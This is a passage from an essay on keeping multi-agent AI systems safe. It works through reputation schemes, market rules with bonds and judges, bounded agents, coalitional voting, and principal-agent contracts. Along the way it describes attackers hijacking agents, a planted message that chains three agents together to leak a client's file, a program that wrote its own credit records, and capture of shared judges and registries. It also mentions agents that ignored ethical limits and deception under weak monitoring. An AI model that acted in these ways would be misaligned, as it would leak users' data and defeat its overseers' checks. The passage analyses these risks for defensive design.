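Now suppose an attacker sometimes controls that agent and makes it vote for the wrong answer. Following the agent always fails on those decisions, while the majority is still right 36 percent of the time. If all decisions matter equally, following the best agent is still better than majority vote unless the attacker controls it on more than 23 percent of them. But if the attacker acts only on decisions worth 100 times as much as the others, the threshold falls to 0.3 percent.

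The record of who is best may also be wrong, and errors compound if past credit increases future credit. Suppose that in every round, a judge overrates A by 5 percent and the system multiplies each member's influence by its rating. After 30 rounds, A has 4.3 times as much influence as an equally good member B. If influence were proportional to the average rating instead, A would have only 5 percent more.

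Luck can have a similar effect even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose two identical agents always succeed and start with one point each. The system assigns each job at random, in proportion to their points, and the agent that does it earns another point. The agent that gets the first job is then twice as likely as the other to get the second. In the long run, its share of the points is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of the agents ends up with more than 90 percent. Starting both with ten points would make this very unlikely, but it would also slow the system's response to a real difference in skill.

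A cap limits the damage from errors and luck. It also limits reliable members when they are outnumbered, as it did in the team with credibility scores. A cap on each agent does little if one owner can spread its influence over several agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore recommends limits on the power and computing resources of owners and groups of agents as well as single agents.

Reputation can also decay. If the system keeps 95 percent of every member's points after each job and adds one point for each member that succeeded, a member that always succeeds levels off at 20 points. If it stops working, it loses half of them over about 14 jobs. A patient attacker would have to keep doing useful work to maintain its score, although it could still strike while the score was high. Decay also hurts spare members, since one needed only once a year would have almost no reputation by then.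 Records of serious harm should probably last longer than ordinary credit, or an attacker could wait for them to fade.

None of this helps if members can write their own records, as H59 did in Eurisko. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes an append-only ledger in which each entry contains a code computed from the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes. But H59 could have added a new entry falsely claiming a discovery, and the ledger would have preserved it. The power to record credit therefore has to belong to someone other than the members who receive it, and that record-keeper then becomes a target for capture.

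### Markets with a referee

A central judge can consider effects that nobody in the team pays for, such as harm to a neighbouring landowner. But the judge has to understand everyone's work, and whoever captures the judge controls all the credit. Prices require less central knowledge, since C only has to know what A's survey is worth to C. But prices can leave out harm to outsiders, and members can manipulate them by colluding.

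Four current proposals approach this choice differently. None includes a test of a complete system, so the evidence for them consists of arguments and tests of some of their parts.

*Distributional AGI Safety* argues that human-level AI might first emerge from a network of specialized agents that trade skills, even though no single agent has all of them. Safety would then depend on the rules of their market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether people designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how freely they interact with the outside economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends a designed market with controlled access to the outside.

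Its protections come in four layers: the market's rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Several layers depend on the same identity registry and on AI judges, so an attacker who captured either could get through more than one layer at once. The proposal lists capture of this central infrastructure among its main risks. Because of these shared dependencies, the four layers together could miss more than the one attack in 10,000 expected if each independently missed one in ten.

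One of its rules would require agents to post a bond before high-stakes work. Suppose a false boundary is worth 50 to A, and the judge catches one fraud in five. The bond must then exceed 250 to deter A. If the judge also wrongly confiscated the bond on 1 percent of honest jobs, A would lose at least 2.50 per honest job on average, more than its Shapley share of 2. A less accurate judge therefore drives out honest members as well as dishonest ones.

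The proposal itself also lists problems. Agents could produce more requests than human reviewers can check, and careful agents could lose business because their safety checks make them slower and more expensive. It suggests certificates that let safer agents charge more. When nobody can tell which agent caused a harm, it would hold the group responsible, as the law does with companies. Like group selection, this gives owners a reason to police their agents but doesn't show them which one to replace. By the proposal's own account, many of its measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

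### Limits on each agent

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, proposes relying less on credit and more on limiting what each agent can know and do. For example, no agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication all at once. A group of limited agents can still perform tasks that none could do alone. Designers can check each agent against a narrow description of its job, trace a failure to one component and have another agent take over.

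Dividing these powers among agents doesn't necessarily stop an attacker from combining them. If agent A reads the web, B holds the client's files and C sends email, a planted message could lead A to ask B for a file and pass it to C. The designer therefore has to limit what passes between agents as well as what each can do. Hyland and colleagues propose restricted, monitored interfaces for this.

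They also consider the danger that the orchestrator, which divides up the work, becomes as powerful as the single large model they want to avoid. To prevent this, they would give orchestrators narrow powers or have several check each other. A harder objection is that useful and dangerous abilities, such as planning and persuasion, may be inseparable. In that case, they would separate planning from permission to act.

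Narrow roles alone may not make agents safe, since agents with narrow jobs in the consulting experiment ignored ethical limits that their instructions didn't mention. Hyland and colleagues don't argue that limited agents are better for every task, and they leave open how to measure which limits remove which abilities.

### Agents as coalitions

A more abstract proposal, coalitional agency, treats every agent as a group of smaller agents with their own beliefs and goals. It rejects the usual idea that such a group should maximize a weighted average of its members' goals. Suppose A and B both want cake, and each values every slice equally. Unequal weights give one of them the whole cake, and equal weights make every division equally good. A and B could also lie about how much they want it.

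The proposal would therefore use procedures that reward honesty: prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and votes to settle goals. One objection is that a weighted average splits the cake if each additional slice is worth less than the last. Even if it doesn't, A and B might agree in advance to give everything to whichever of them takes fewer resources to supply. The reply is that such a deal depends on honest bargaining, and that the loser would have a strong reason to break it.

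The voting rule also affects how much a hijacker can control. One rule picks a ballot at random and adopts that member's choice, which removes any reason to misstate one's favorite in a single vote. But a hijacker with 10 percent of the votes would decide 10 percent of the questions, including some of the most important, whereas under majority rule it could change only close votes. Members could also start from extreme positions to win concessions, and traders in a prediction market could profit by interfering with the events they bet on.

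Economy of Minds tested auctions among language-model agents, but not the prediction markets or votes. Coalitional agency as a whole does not yet have a complete mathematical theory.

### Supervisors and hidden work

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervisor that delegates work it can't fully observe. An agent may hide its characteristics before it gets the job, which economists call adverse selection, or hide its actions afterwards, which they call moral hazard. The resulting loss to the supervisor is called agency loss. On this view, deception by a language model is a predictable response to weak monitoring and conflicting goals, and designers should change the rules so that agents do better by being honest.

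Their example is a gold miner who either works hard or shirks. Hard work finds gold worth 2,000 with a probability of two-thirds and gold worth 500 otherwise, and shirking reverses these odds. A wage of w gives the miner utility √w, and working hard subtracts 10 from that utility. The employer sees only the gold found. Rauba and colleagues recommend a wage of 100 for a good result and nothing for a bad one.

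This contract doesn't work with their own numbers. A miner who worked hard would average (2/3) × 10 − 10 = −3.3, while one who shirked would average (1/3) × 10 = 3.3. The bonus would have to be 900 to make hard work worthwhile, which would leave the employer an average profit of 900. Paying nothing and letting the miner shirk would earn 1,000, so the employer does best to accept the agency loss. If the employer could see how hard the miner worked, a wage of 100 would be just enough and the profit would be 1,400, so better monitoring is worth up to 400.

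Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that language models aren't rational by pointing out that developers train them to maximize an objective. But a model in use may not pursue the objective it was trained on. If its weights are fixed, it also doesn't learn from a bonus. Rauba and colleagues also address the objection that better tools will make agents' work visible, replying that much of a model's computation is hard to interpret and that a supervisor that checked everything would gain little from delegating. They leave the design of actual contracts, audits and reputation systems to future research.

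In their framework, a supervisor can restrict the possible outcomes as well as change the rewards. A restriction works even on an agent that doesn't respond to rewards. For surveyor A, the supervisor could refuse any boundary that differs from the land registry by more than a metre. This would block the two-metre fraud, but it would also block an honest correction of a registry error larger than a metre.
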